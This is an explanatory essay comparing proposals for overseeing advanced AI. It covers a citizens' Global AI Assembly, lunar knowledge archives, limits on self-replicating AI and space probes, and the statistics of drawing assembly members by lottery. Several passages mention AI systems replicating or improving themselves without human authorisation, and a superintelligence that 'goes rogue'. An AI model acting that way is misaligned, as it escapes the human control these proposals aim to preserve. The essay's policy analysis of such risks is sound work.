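# Global assemblies, lunar knowledge vaults and bans on self-replicating AI in space as proposals for overseeing advanced AI

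## The three proposals and the oversight they are meant to provide

AI governance is the rules and institutions people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence (AI) is made and used. Most of it now lies with national governments, the European Union and the companies that build AI systems. Over the past few years, several groups have proposed less familiar arrangements: a global assembly of ordinary citizens that would set rules for AI, an archive of human knowledge on the Moon, and bans or limits on AI systems that copy themselves or build copies of themselves in space.

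The three proposals concern advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time and the more capable ones that developers expect to follow. Because the systems that qualify change as the technology improves, a rule about advanced AI needs a way to specify which ones it currently covers. The usual proxy is compute, the chips and processing capacity that train and run AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, would commit states to developing no AI system beyond a fixed amount of computing power, called the Moratorium Threshold. It would also require them to regulate any developer whose systems pass a Danger Threshold, and a separate article covers revising both figures.

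The same draft would completely ban superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Inspectors can enforce a cap on compute by counting chips, but enforcing this ban would require people to agree on a test of ability, and preferably to apply it before the system exists.

### Who proposes what

One Project, an organisation co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA). Its paper *How to Make AI Serve the Public* argues that a handful of competing companies are making decisions for everyone and answer only to their investors. GAIA would be an international institution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. Its core would be citizens' assemblies, groups chosen by lottery to reflect a population, which hear evidence and deliberate before they decide.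 The assemblies would set goals and red lines (things AI systems or their makers must never do). Experts would turn these into technical standards, and existing governments would do most of the enforcing.

Lunar archives address another problem, the loss of human knowledge. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) proposes a data store on the Moon that engineers would load before launch and then update by laser link from Earth. Settlers already living on the Moon would use it if disaster struck Earth. A simpler archive, the Arch Mission Foundation's Lunar Library, is already there. It consists of text etched on thin sheets of nickel and landed on 22 February 2024, according to *Time, bits, and nickel* (2024). On 1 December 2026 Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, suggested storing as much knowledge as possible on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space.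 Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) notes that he has no launch date, budget or official mission for it.

Calling these archives AI policy is a stretch. Ezell and his co-authors list weapons of mass destruction, artificial pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids among the gravest risks, but not AI. The link to AI comes from Musk. In an interview quoted in Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*, he gave a superintelligence that "goes rogue" as one of his reasons for preserving human knowledge.

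Some proposals on self-replication concern software, where an AI system copies its own program and model onto other computers and runs there. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives, as one example of a red line, a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This example is not specific to space. More than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, had signed the call when its organisers released it at the United Nations in September 2025, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

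Engineers have long imagined space probes that would physically replicate, making working copies of themselves from raw materials as they spread from one star system to the next. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes a proposal by Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University in Canada, to build a cap on the number of replication cycles into such machines so that their population cannot grow out of control. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent enforcer, the "nightwatchman", which would stop colonists from sending out further probes without a copy of it on board. "Ban" describes these proposals only loosely, because the prohibition in the red lines call covers software and lets humans authorise exceptions, while Ellery and Forethought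 would both permit replication under conditions.

No known text combines an assembly, a lunar archive and a rule on self-replication in space. The closest is the *Artificial Intelligence Accords*, a model treaty that Super Duper Space Force, a small online group, published in June 2026. It includes an international review body and a clause against systems that "replicate beyond authorization", but no citizens' assembly or archive, and it has no official standing. The proposals have some personal and intellectual connections, as is ordinary in a small field. Carson Ezell, first author of the lunar backup paper, also helped found a group that works on space governance. Forethought took the nightwatchman from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. A person can still accept any one of the proposals and reject the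 rest.

### The five jobs of oversight

People use "oversight" to mean at least five different jobs. An institution can be good at one and have no means of doing another, so it helps to distinguish them.

| Job | What it consists of | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Deciding what people may and may not do | A town council fixes a speed limit |
| Monitoring | Watching what goes on | A roadside camera measures the speed of passing cars |
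| Verifying | Checking by technical or physical means that a party keeps an agreement | An inspector pumps petrol into a measuring can to see whether the station sells full litres |
| Enforcing | Stopping a breach or making it costly | A court takes away a dangerous driver's licence |
| Keeping records | Preserving an account of what happened | An aircraft's black box stores flight data for investigators to read after a crash |

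Monitoring and verifying are the easiest to confuse. Forethought gives the example of two people in different galaxies who agree that each will run certain software for the other's benefit. Each could monitor from afar whether the other's computers were running, but could not verify that they were running the promised software, because computers running something else would look much the same. An inspector who can see a data centre on Earth only from outside faces the same difficulty.

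LawAI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new international bodies and sorts them into seven institutional models. These models are useful for comparing whole organisations, but less useful here, because a lunar archive is hardly an institution and a replication cap is a feature of a machine.

The proposals seem to cover the five jobs very unevenly. One Project has given the most thought to setting rules. It leaves most enforcement to governments and names no inspectorate of its own, which is odd given that the IAEA is best known for inspection. The lunar archive would only keep records. Ezell and colleagues themselves compare it to a black box. It would hold documents and images of the mistakes that led up to a disaster, as well as books and genomes. Forethought would have a single machine monitor, verify and enforce, but leaves largely open who would write the rules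 for it.

The three schemes are not really rivals, but even together they would be incomplete, because nobody would have the clear task of verifying what AI developers on Earth are doing. Records kept on Earth would also be of more immediate use than those in a lunar vault. Carnegie Council (2023) proposed a global AI observatory that would start with a standard database of incidents involving AI systems, arguing that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand.

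### Why some authors look beyond states and companies

The most common reason is competition between companies. Suppose two developers would each prefer to test a model for six more months. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors. Both therefore release early, even though each would have been content to wait if the other did too. A rule that binds them equally removes this penalty for caution. One Project argues that nothing else can, because any company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

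This is a good argument for a binding rule, but not yet for a citizens' assembly, because a rule from any authority with enough reach would end the race just as well. One Project partly concedes this, saying that any binding standard would help. It argues that a democratic standard would have more legitimacy, be harder for industry to capture and be more likely to survive changes of government. The AI Futures Project starts from a similar worry but proposes a different plan. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reports it, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and forcing laboratories to be more open, and would spread power across more companies and countries. This would decentralise ownership, but Axios mentions no new world body.

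Another fear is that one government will capture the technology, or the rules for it. As an example, One Project writes that the US Department of War designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safety guardrails, and then accepted nearly identical terms from a competitor. The essay *how to make the future better* argues that once a state no longer needs human labour for its economy or its army, its rulers have less reason to heed the public, so even a democracy that came to dominate through AI might turn autocratic. The essay's remedies, however, still rely on states. It suggests a multilateral project to build the technology, or a larger role for democracies other than the United States in the supply of chips.

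One Project also relies on states. It expects a few democratic governments to enforce the assembly's rules through their control of the supply of advanced chips, and it says that China need not take part. GAIA would thus move rule-making from national governments to the assembly but leave enforcement power with the governments that hold it now. How well this protects against national capture depends on whether those governments would obey an assembly that ruled against them.

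The case for archives is about survival and has little to do with who holds power. Ezell and colleagues note that people have already put long-term stores in mines, on mountains and in the Arctic. But a large enough disaster could reach even remote places, and survivors might not know the stores exist. Musk also argues that digital records are useless without electricity and working machines to read them, so he prefers text laser-engraved in stone or a similar material. The one political argument comes from Ezell and colleagues, who think a shared international archive would be less vulnerable in a war between great powers than one that belonged to a single side.

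### Why others look to space

The rules for space are unfinished, and people who want new kinds of governance see this as an opportunity. Williams and Mehta argue in *We can build cities on the Moon—but who will govern them?* that early habits of sharing information and using land could shape activity on the Moon for decades. They also note that norms under the US-led Artemis Accords do not apply to China, which has not signed. *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024* (Miller, 2024) summarises a talk by Antonino Salmeri of the Lunar Policy Platform on three routes to new rules: through UN bodies, among small groups of cooperating states, or in forums that include non-governmental parties. At the same workshop, Chris Johnson of the Secure World Foundation asked whether states may do anything in space that the law does not expressly forbid. If they may, a self-replicating factory on the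 Moon could be lawful because no rule expressly prohibits it.

Although space law is unfinished, space will probably not be a place without governments. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory, but it also requires them to oversee their private operators and lets owners keep their property. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) concludes that these provisions extend state jurisdiction into space. It also concludes from historical precedent that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed.

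A more modest idea is to use space as a trial. *Announcing the Space Futures Initiative* (Ezell, Chang and Willner, 2022), which introduced a research and education group, drew a comment from a reader who doubted that space governance could become important before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Ezell agreed that concrete space regulations might well not matter much before then, but suggested another possible use for them. Space and AI are both in some sense unprecedented, and both may require deep reform of existing institutions. Regulators could therefore test a model such as adaptive governance, in which they revise rules as evidence comes in, on space activity and learn from the results before applying it to AI.

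The suggestion is only a few lines long and names no actual experiment, so it would be unfair to hold it to a high standard, but there are reasons to doubt it. A trial is useful only if its results arrive in time, and AI is moving faster than space law. A trial should also be easy to undo, but Jonas Vollmer of Polaris Ventures told the 2024 workshop that early space settlements will be hard to change once people have established them. AI models are also harder for regulators to observe than satellites, which are large enough to track, because a model is a file that someone can copy in private. Lessons from space would probably apply best to AI hardware, meaning chips and the buildings or spacecraft that hold them.

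That hardware may soon be in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan for a million satellites that would serve as data centres (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). The company expects to start deploying them as early as 2028 (CBS News, *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*). It also plans factories on the Moon. Much of this may be delayed or never happen, but regulators now have a licensed project to consider.

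## How a global AI assembly would be chosen and organised

A citizens' assembly resembles a jury, but has a longer brief and facilitators who help its members discuss the evidence. Members are chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. Its appeal is that members don't need to win votes or, as One Project points out, please donors.

Organisers usually choose assembly members in two steps. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, part of a handbook for assembly organisers, describes a random draw from the whole population, followed by a selection that makes the final group match that population on demographic traits and sometimes on attitudes. The second step relies on stratifying, or dividing the population into groups and fixing how many seats each group gets. A city can make the first draw from a list of addresses. At a discussion reported by Democracy Without Borders, Caroline Vernaillen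 of the campaign group Democracy International observed that nobody keeps such a list for the world. She added that language, technology and visas make taking part harder for some people than for others.

### Drawing 100 people from 8.2 billion

Suppose someone had a perfect register of the world's population and drew 100 names from it at random. Each person would have a 1 in 82 million chance of being chosen. A country of 10 million people would average 100 × 10 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.12 members per draw. Its chance of getting at least one member would be 1 − (1 − 10/8,200)^100, or about 11.5%. About half of the world's countries have fewer than 10 million people.

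Adding seats raises the chance only slowly. With 1,000 members, the same country has a 70% chance of having a member, and it takes about 2,500 to reach 95%. In 2021 a civil-society project drew 100 locations by lot for a world assembly on climate and hoped to draw 1,000 another time, according to Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants*. But the world assembly on food and climate that met in early 2026 had 105 members. Its organisers kept it small because they believe people have better discussions in smaller groups, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*.

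Most countries would have no member in an assembly of 100, and how much that matters depends on what members are meant to represent. WCA, a project for a world citizens' assembly, wants them to bring their own experience and not to act as delegates of their nations. By that standard, 100 people do quite well, since a view held by only 3% of humanity has a 95% chance of at least one supporter among them. But some small places have a large and particular stake in AI. Guerreschi (2024), in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, put Taiwan's share of AI chip production at 80–90%. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so a simple lottery of 100 would include someone from there only about a quarter of the time.

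Stratifying by region, the obvious fix, helps less than one might expect. The table compares three ways of filling 100 seats, using rounded populations of 4.8 billion for Asia, 1.55 billion for Africa and 47 million for Oceania.

| Method | Chance of a member: country of 10 million in Africa | Chance of a member: country of 10 million in Oceania | One person's odds in Asia | One person's odds in Oceania |
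|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lottery | 11.5% | 11.5% | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 82 million |
| Regional seats roughly in proportion to population (Asia 58, Africa 19, Oceania 1) | 11.6% | 21% | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 47 million |
| At least five seats for every region (Asia 54, Africa 19, Oceania 5) | 11.6% | 70% | 1 in 89 million | 1 in 9.4 million |

Allocating seats to continents by population removes some of the luck of a simple lottery, in which Asia, with about 59% of humanity, would get between 49 and 69 of the 100 seats in 95 draws out of 100. The climate assembly of 2021 aimed for 60% of its members to come from Asia, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021). But the African country gains almost nothing, because it now has a larger share of Africa's 19 seats instead of a small share of all 100. Oceania gains a little, but only because the organisers have rounded its exact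 entitlement of 0.57 of a seat up to one.

Organisers have to over-represent small places to make them likely to appear. With a minimum of five seats per region, someone in Oceania is more than nine times as likely to be chosen as someone in Asia. This weakens the equal chance of selection that made the lottery fair. It also makes the assembly's votes a poorer guide to what an informed world public would think, unless someone reweights them afterwards.

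Organisers want to balance other traits as well as region. Six regions, two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education make 144 combinations, which is more than the number of seats. Organisers therefore have to match the total for each trait separately, and cannot promise a seat to, say, older African women who left school early. The choice of traits also affects who gets the seats. WCA proposes to stratify by income, and in its example 122 of the 171 seats would go to people it classes as poor or low-income and 12 to people with high incomes.

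Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes the compromise that organisers used to choose members of the 2026 food assembly. An algorithm first picked points on a map, using NASA population data to give everyone a nearly equal chance of selection. The organisers departed from equal chances by capping the seats for any one country or UN region, requiring at least 60 countries, and giving slightly more weight to places vulnerable to climate change. Staff looked for a trusted community organisation near each point, and each organisation recruited five to ten candidates. A second algorithm chose one candidate per point so that the whole group resembled the world in gender, age, education and other characteristics.

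The selection process is weakest where it relies on community organisations, because even fair algorithms cannot choose a person whom no local group knows or thinks to ask. An assembly on AI would also have to decide who deserves extra weight. Climate vulnerability can be measured with maps and indices, whereas exposure to AI could mean having a job at risk, living near a data centre or living in a country with no AI industry.

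Some scholars doubt that random selection should be the ideal. *How to constitute global citizens' forums* compares it with selecting people for demographic diversity, for a spread of viewpoints, for what they would gain from taking part, or for how strongly the decision affects them. It recommends mixing methods according to the forum's purpose, which seems right for AI. Giving everyone an equal chance of selection suits a question such as which systems nobody should ever build, because the answer could affect everyone, but it is much less suitable for deciding rules on data labellers' pay.

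### Three meanings of "decentralised"

If one group of 100 people cannot represent the world, an alternative is to convene several groups, and most of the designs for AI do this in some way. Their supporters tend to call the result decentralised, which can mean three things: the work happens in many places, many separate bodies can each decide something without asking a central one, or the AI systems, companies and chips have many owners.

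An arrangement can be decentralized in one of these senses but not the others. The Global Citizens' Assembly says a "decentralized global team" ran its food assembly. That is accurate geographically, because members joined online from more than 60 countries, each with help from a local host. But they formed a single assembly and adopted one set of recommendations. A global AI assembly on the same model would also leave ownership unchanged.

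### The Global AI Assembly

One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) in which citizens would set the goals and red lines, and experts would turn them into technical standards. Citizens would also decide what developers must disclose and how to share the wealth that AI creates.

The experts' choices could determine whether a red line has any effect. Suppose that an assembly rules that no AI system may help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The experts would then have to choose the tests, the score at which a system fails, and whether a developer must repeat the tests after each update. If they set the failing score too high, the red line would have no effect, even though the assembly's wording was unchanged. One Project makes the experts accountable to the assemblies. However, people chosen by lottery normally go home when their assembly ends, so somebody would have to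 stay on or come back to judge the standards. A permanent assembly with rotating members could do this, but One Project gives no size, term of office or voting rule.

GAIA would also divide decisions among levels by subsidiarity, the principle that each decision belongs at the level closest to the people it affects. Residents would decide whether a data centre comes to their town, how their city uses AI in public services and how to spend local revenue from AI. City and state assemblies would set standards for what public bodies may buy. Safety and environmental standards would stay global, because otherwise places might compete for investment by lowering them.

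These examples overlap. A data centre that draws heavily on a town's water is both a local planning matter and an environmental one. Federations generally have a court or another arbiter to settle disputes over who decides in such cases, but One Project does not name one for GAIA.

It is also unclear what passes from one level to the next. One Project says that each level "feeds upward", which could mean recommendations or people. *Federated Assemblies*, a paper on algorithms for random selection, explores the second possibility, with members of a parent assembly drawn by lot from the assemblies below it. Suppose three local assemblies of ten members each represent populations of 6 million, 3 million and 1 million. If organisers fill a ten-seat parent assembly by drawing from all 30 members at random, each population can expect a third of the seats. To reflect the population sizes, the draw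 has to take six members from the first assembly, three from the second and one from the third. There are more constraints when there are many levels or when people belong to several assemblies at once. The paper's main contribution is a set of algorithms with different guarantees of representation.

One Project would combine assemblies with other ways of making decisions. For speed, people could delegate their votes on particular topics to representatives they trust. Referendums could ratify what an assembly has worked out, and residents would decide directly how to spend part of a public budget, a process called participatory budgeting. One Project expects an assembly to produce a policy within weeks. On military matters, the assembly would set the framework but not approve individual classified operations.

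GAIA goes further on ownership than most other designs. One Project wants the public to hold a governing share in every AI company above a certain size, through means such as golden shares (shares with decisive voting rights), public investment funds or community trusts. It also wants a public dividend from AI's productivity gains. On paper, GAIA is decentralised in all three senses, although its safety rules would come from a single global source.

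The ownership plan would create a conflict of interest in rule-making. GAIA or its sister bodies would write safety rules for AI companies, own large stakes in them and pay out the proceeds. A rule that delayed a profitable product would therefore cut the money available for child care or retraining. One Project accepts this risk because it considers licensing without ownership too weak. It argues that US broadcasters, whom Congress had bound to serve the public, lobbied until those duties meant nothing. Lobbying and conflicts of interest are both real dangers, and separate assemblies for the rules and the money would at least reduce the second.

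### Five templates for citizen deliberation

GAIA is a single complete scheme, whereas *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (Davies, 2024) sets out five templates with their strengths and weaknesses. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, published it after interviews and workshops with specialists in AI and in public deliberation.

| Template | How it would work | Sense in which it is decentralised |
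|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Citizens examine the results of AI summits and scientific reports | Hardly at all, since it attaches to existing central forums |
| Independent global assembly | One group deliberates on AI, separately from governments and companies | Many places, if members join from home |
| Distributed dialogues | Groups around the world hold their own discussions and organisers combine the results | Many places |
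| Collective intelligence process | Large numbers of people contribute through software that helps to gather and sort their views | Many places |
| AI topics in other processes | Assemblies that already exist for another purpose take up a question about AI | Many places, and many decision-makers where the host assembly has real powers |

None of the five would change who owns AI, but they differ in who has to agree before they can start. The review needs the cooperation of a summit or a scientific panel, whereas anyone with enough funding and time could convene an independent assembly. A report presented by Democracy Without Borders recommends that the UN General Assembly set up a permanent framework through which UN agencies could call assemblies as needed. The General Assembly would do this under Article 22 of the UN Charter, which allows it to create subsidiary bodies.

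Organisers have tried to put some of these ideas into practice, with mixed success. A coalition formed around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 planned a version of the distributed dialogues, together with a global deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of people after they have had the chance to discuss the subject. Democracy Without Borders gives the target for 2025–2026 as 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries. The independent assembly has moved more slowly. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, was to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026. However, the assembly that met that January discussed food instead.

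The Citizens' Track on AI, a hybrid model, now has the most organised support. Its supporters launched it in Geneva in July 2026, at a meeting that coincided with the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. Connected by Data (2026) lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly among the meeting's co-organisers. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a plan in which local groups would hold their own assemblies and international forums would create "docking points", fixed occasions on which officials hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) notes that a Sheffield researcher worked on the accompanying white paper. Officials would have to consider the assemblies' recommendations but would not have to adopt them, so the track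 would spread discussion over many places without changing who makes the decisions.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks that assemblies alone may be too slow. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes three tiers that would run at different speeds. First, the large AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and would have a draft charter within months. Next, people would deliberate online, with AI systems facilitating, and correct the draft. Last, countries and towns would hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a final global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the text. If time ran short, the world would still have the early draft.

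Her first tier can reach many people. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But all of them already used the company's product, and a large sample does not correct that bias. A properly drawn sample of a hundred people could provide more information about the views of those who avoid AI. Landemore admits that such a document would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models tend to understate the moral diversity of the people whose views they summarise. Her remedies include regional breakdowns and the use of several models that check one another. A few companies would also control the channel through which the public told them what to do, which is partly why Landemore wants the UN to convene the last stage.

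### A constituent assembly of states

Rufo Guerreschi, a campaigner based in Rome, thought that a new institution needs a founding charter before a programme of deliberation. In *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), he planned to convene a constituent assembly, a body that writes such a charter, for two months in Geneva in 2025. He modelled it on the 1787 convention that drafted the US constitution.

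Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, suggest that as few as seven diverse states could agree on a mandate and election rules, then recruit dozens more before the assembly met. The charter would take effect once 65% of the participating states had ratified it, close to the American precedent of nine states out of thirteen, or 69%. The threshold is meant to avoid vetoes, which Guerreschi blames for the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear weapons and energy under an international authority.

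Under the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, the name of his campaign at the time, citizens of the participating states would directly elect 20% of the delegates, and another 5% would be chosen by lot. The other 75% would presumably be state delegates. An assembly of 400 would then have 300 state delegates, 80 elected ones and 20 chosen by lot. Twenty people are far too few to represent the world's population, and the country of 10 million would have only about a 2.4% chance of having anyone among them. They might raise difficult questions, but they could not outvote either of the other groups, so it would be misleading to call the whole assembly a citizens' assembly.

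The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would also weight votes, mainly by population and gross domestic product (GDP). Its reasons are that states differ greatly in power and that over three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. The weight of GDP would fall to zero as literacy and internet access spread. That would take years, and the assembly would last two months, so the rule must be meant for the organisation that the charter creates.

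The initiative gives no formula for weighting votes. If each country's share of the votes were the average of its shares of world population and world GDP, and every state joined, the United States, with about 4% of the people and 26% of the output, would have about 15% of the votes. India, with about 18% and 4%, would have about 11%. Once GDP no longer counted, the American share would drop to about 4% and India's would rise to about 18%. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists easier recruitment of powerful states as the main advantage of weighted voting, and a higher risk of exploitation for weaker members as a disadvantage. Phasing out the GDP weighting would reduce that advantage, because the United States would know before signing that its share was due to fall.

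The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each apply at any time, but the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would hold either one's membership in suspension until the other also joined. This would prevent either country from shaping the organisation alone, and neither would have to accept limits while its rival stayed free of them. However, each could keep the other out by not joining. Neither could block the whole organisation this way, but Guerreschi himself says that its safety aims require all or nearly all of the most powerful nations.

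The other states would still have reasons to go ahead. Early members would get temporary economic and voting privileges, and the organisation would run a laboratory costing $15 billion or more as a joint venture, paying dividends to member states and their citizens. Two other agencies would set and enforce safety rules and certify secure communications. Guerreschi's plan would spread ownership of the laboratory and give many states a part in writing the charter, but authority over safety would be highly centralised, because the organisation could ban dangerous AI everywhere.

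Guerreschi has since shifted his plans a long way towards the great powers. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) still proposed a constituent assembly, but adapted it to give the United States, China and other powerful states more say. By the end of that year, his coalition had turned from recruiting states in general to persuading people with influence over President Trump, and it now seeks a treaty led by Washington and Beijing. Its page on a funding site describes a budget of about $7,500 a month and one full-time director. The failure of such a small effort to gather dozens of governments is weak evidence against the design, but the change of course suggests that its main advocate no longer expects smaller states to go first.

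### The case for building locally

Stefaan Verhulst of the research centre GovLab and Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, strongly support citizens' assemblies but have doubts about a global one. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they argue that no global public authority has the means to enforce its decisions. They also think that global discussions produce recommendations too broad to use, and they cite the one-sentence statements of the earlier climate assembly.

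Verhulst and Chwalisz would spend the money on local and regional assemblies instead. People who live with a system know things about it that a distant panel does not. Values also differ, so patients in one country may accept an AI tool in their hospitals that patients in another would refuse. They also argue that people trust a process more when they can watch it and affect the outcome, and that AI projects need a community's informal consent as well as legal permission. Such an assembly would typically consider what rules a health service should follow, or how students and teachers at a university may use generative AI. GovLab's database already lists 153 local initiatives on governing AI.

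"Local" is a slightly misleading label for this position, because Verhulst and Chwalisz also recommend citizens' assemblies on AI policy for the European Union, which has about 450 million inhabitants. They say they do not reject global governance, but they insist that an assembly should advise somebody who can act. Their position is most clearly decentralised in the second of the three senses, since each town, university or region would decide something for itself.

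A town council can refuse to buy an AI system for its hospital, but it has no influence over how the developer trained the underlying model or tested it before release. Patel and Wilson argue that a handful of companies and state-backed laboratories hold power over AI at the global level, so public pressure has to be organised there too. On the lack of enforcement, Claire Mellier told International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, that the Global Citizens' Assembly works with institutions but does not depend on them for success, because citizens can drive change without their support.

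Mellier's answer is more convincing for climate, where households and towns can cut some emissions by themselves, than for the training of advanced AI, which only a few companies can do. Patel and Wilson are right that those companies operate worldwide, but several of the leading ones have their headquarters in California. An assembly that advised the California legislature might have more influence over them than one that advised the UN, but it would leave out more than 99% of the people their systems affect.

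## Whether an assembly could set binding rules

A rule can bind in law, so that some authority may punish whoever breaks it, or only in politics, where a leader has promised to follow it and would pay a price for backing out. Nearly all citizens' assemblies so far have been advisory. To give a global one legal force, states would have to accept its decisions in advance by treaty, or pass each of its rules into national law. The argument that this could work has four premises, although no single author sets it out in this form:

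1. The people whom AI affects should set limits on it.
2. A lottery can choose a group that represents them.
3. That group can judge the questions well.
4. States and companies would comply with its decisions.

Much depends on whether an assembly's rules are followed. If they are ignored, the assembly is only an adviser, even if it is representative and sensible.

### Having a say and having the last word

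António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 by warning of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. His complaint reflects what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The principle also has a practical justification, because the people subject to a system often notice its faults first. Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* cites Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded welfare repayments from many people who owed nothing.

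People who want AI regulated may not want a global assembly to write the rules. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey across 42 countries in which 70% of people thought AI regulation necessary. Before the Swiss citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025, organisers asked 734 residents who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI. The Swiss government was chosen by 31% and international organisations by 7%, while 27% did not know (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

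One objection is that elected governments appoint regulators, rather than patients, to set the safe dose of a medicine, and could do the same for AI. The usual reply is that a government answers only to its own citizens, whereas a model built in one country affects people everywhere, most of whom cannot vote there. That is a good reason to give those people a say, but a weaker reason to let a hundred of them make the final decision. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that binding assemblies would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few strangers. Supporters can answer that a randomly chosen group will probably decide as the rest of us would, given the same time and evidence. This is true only if the lottery works and the evidence is fair.

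### What happened when organisers drew lots

The best evidence on assemblies chosen by worldwide lottery comes from the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which met online around the COP26 climate summit of 2021. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), using 48 interviews, surveys of members and observation of their discussions. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation was not fully independent, but many of its findings are unflattering.

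Organisers recruited members in much the same way as for the later food assembly. Local organisations put forward 675 candidates, and a second lottery chose the 100 members from them. On paper, the members closely matched the world's population. Half were women, and 32% said that climate change was not a global crisis, against a target of 33%.

The method was less random in practice. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiter and recruit, but some recruiters put forward friends, colleagues or people they knew from a language course. Pandemic lockdowns often prevented recruiters from knocking on doors, and one in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. In such places, the second lottery could only draw from people in somebody's social circle.

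Switzerland had the population register that the world lacks, and recruitment was still difficult. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking regions. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered the questionnaire and 177, about one in 40 of those invited, were willing to give up four days. The organisers then drew 40 members from these volunteers, partly correcting the imbalance in who had come forward. University graduates made up 44% of respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. People well to the right politically fell from 11% of respondents to 7% of volunteers, and the draw raised their share only to 8%, or three people.

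The questionnaire asked about attitudes to AI, but the draw did not balance participants by attitude. That seems a mistake for an assembly on AI. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew little about it from replying. Even a careful selection among volunteers cannot include people who never replied.

The political theorist John Dryzek makes the best case for the 2021 assembly in a foreword to its evaluation. He compares it with the available alternatives, such as the UN's haphazard public consultations on its development goals, and it does well by that standard. This is persuasive for an advisory assembly, but one that makes binding rules would have to compare well with parliaments and treaty conferences. Including a recruiter's friend from a language course is harder to defend when members make law than when they give evidence.

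### Judgement, experts and the agenda

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide. It cites research suggesting that these produce well-reasoned recommendations and make opinion less polarised. Although some of its authors advocate the method, the paper acknowledges that it is slow, expensive and hard to scale up.

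Members of the 2021 assembly did more learning than arguing. They tended to treat facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates, and they had few chances to question expert testimony because much of it was pre-recorded. The range of opinion was also narrower than expected from recruitment. Nearly a third of members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. People can accept the science without seeing a global crisis, and the evidence may have changed some minds. Radical criticism of capitalism was also missing. The evaluators suggest one reason is that the experts who chose the evidence had given less room to "degrowth", the idea of deliberately shrinking economies, than to action possible within five years.

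The choice of experts would matter even more for AI, because specialists disagree about its dangers far more than climate scientists disagree about warming. An assembly that heard mainly from people who expect superintelligence soon would probably set different red lines from one that heard mainly from people worried about biased software and lost jobs.

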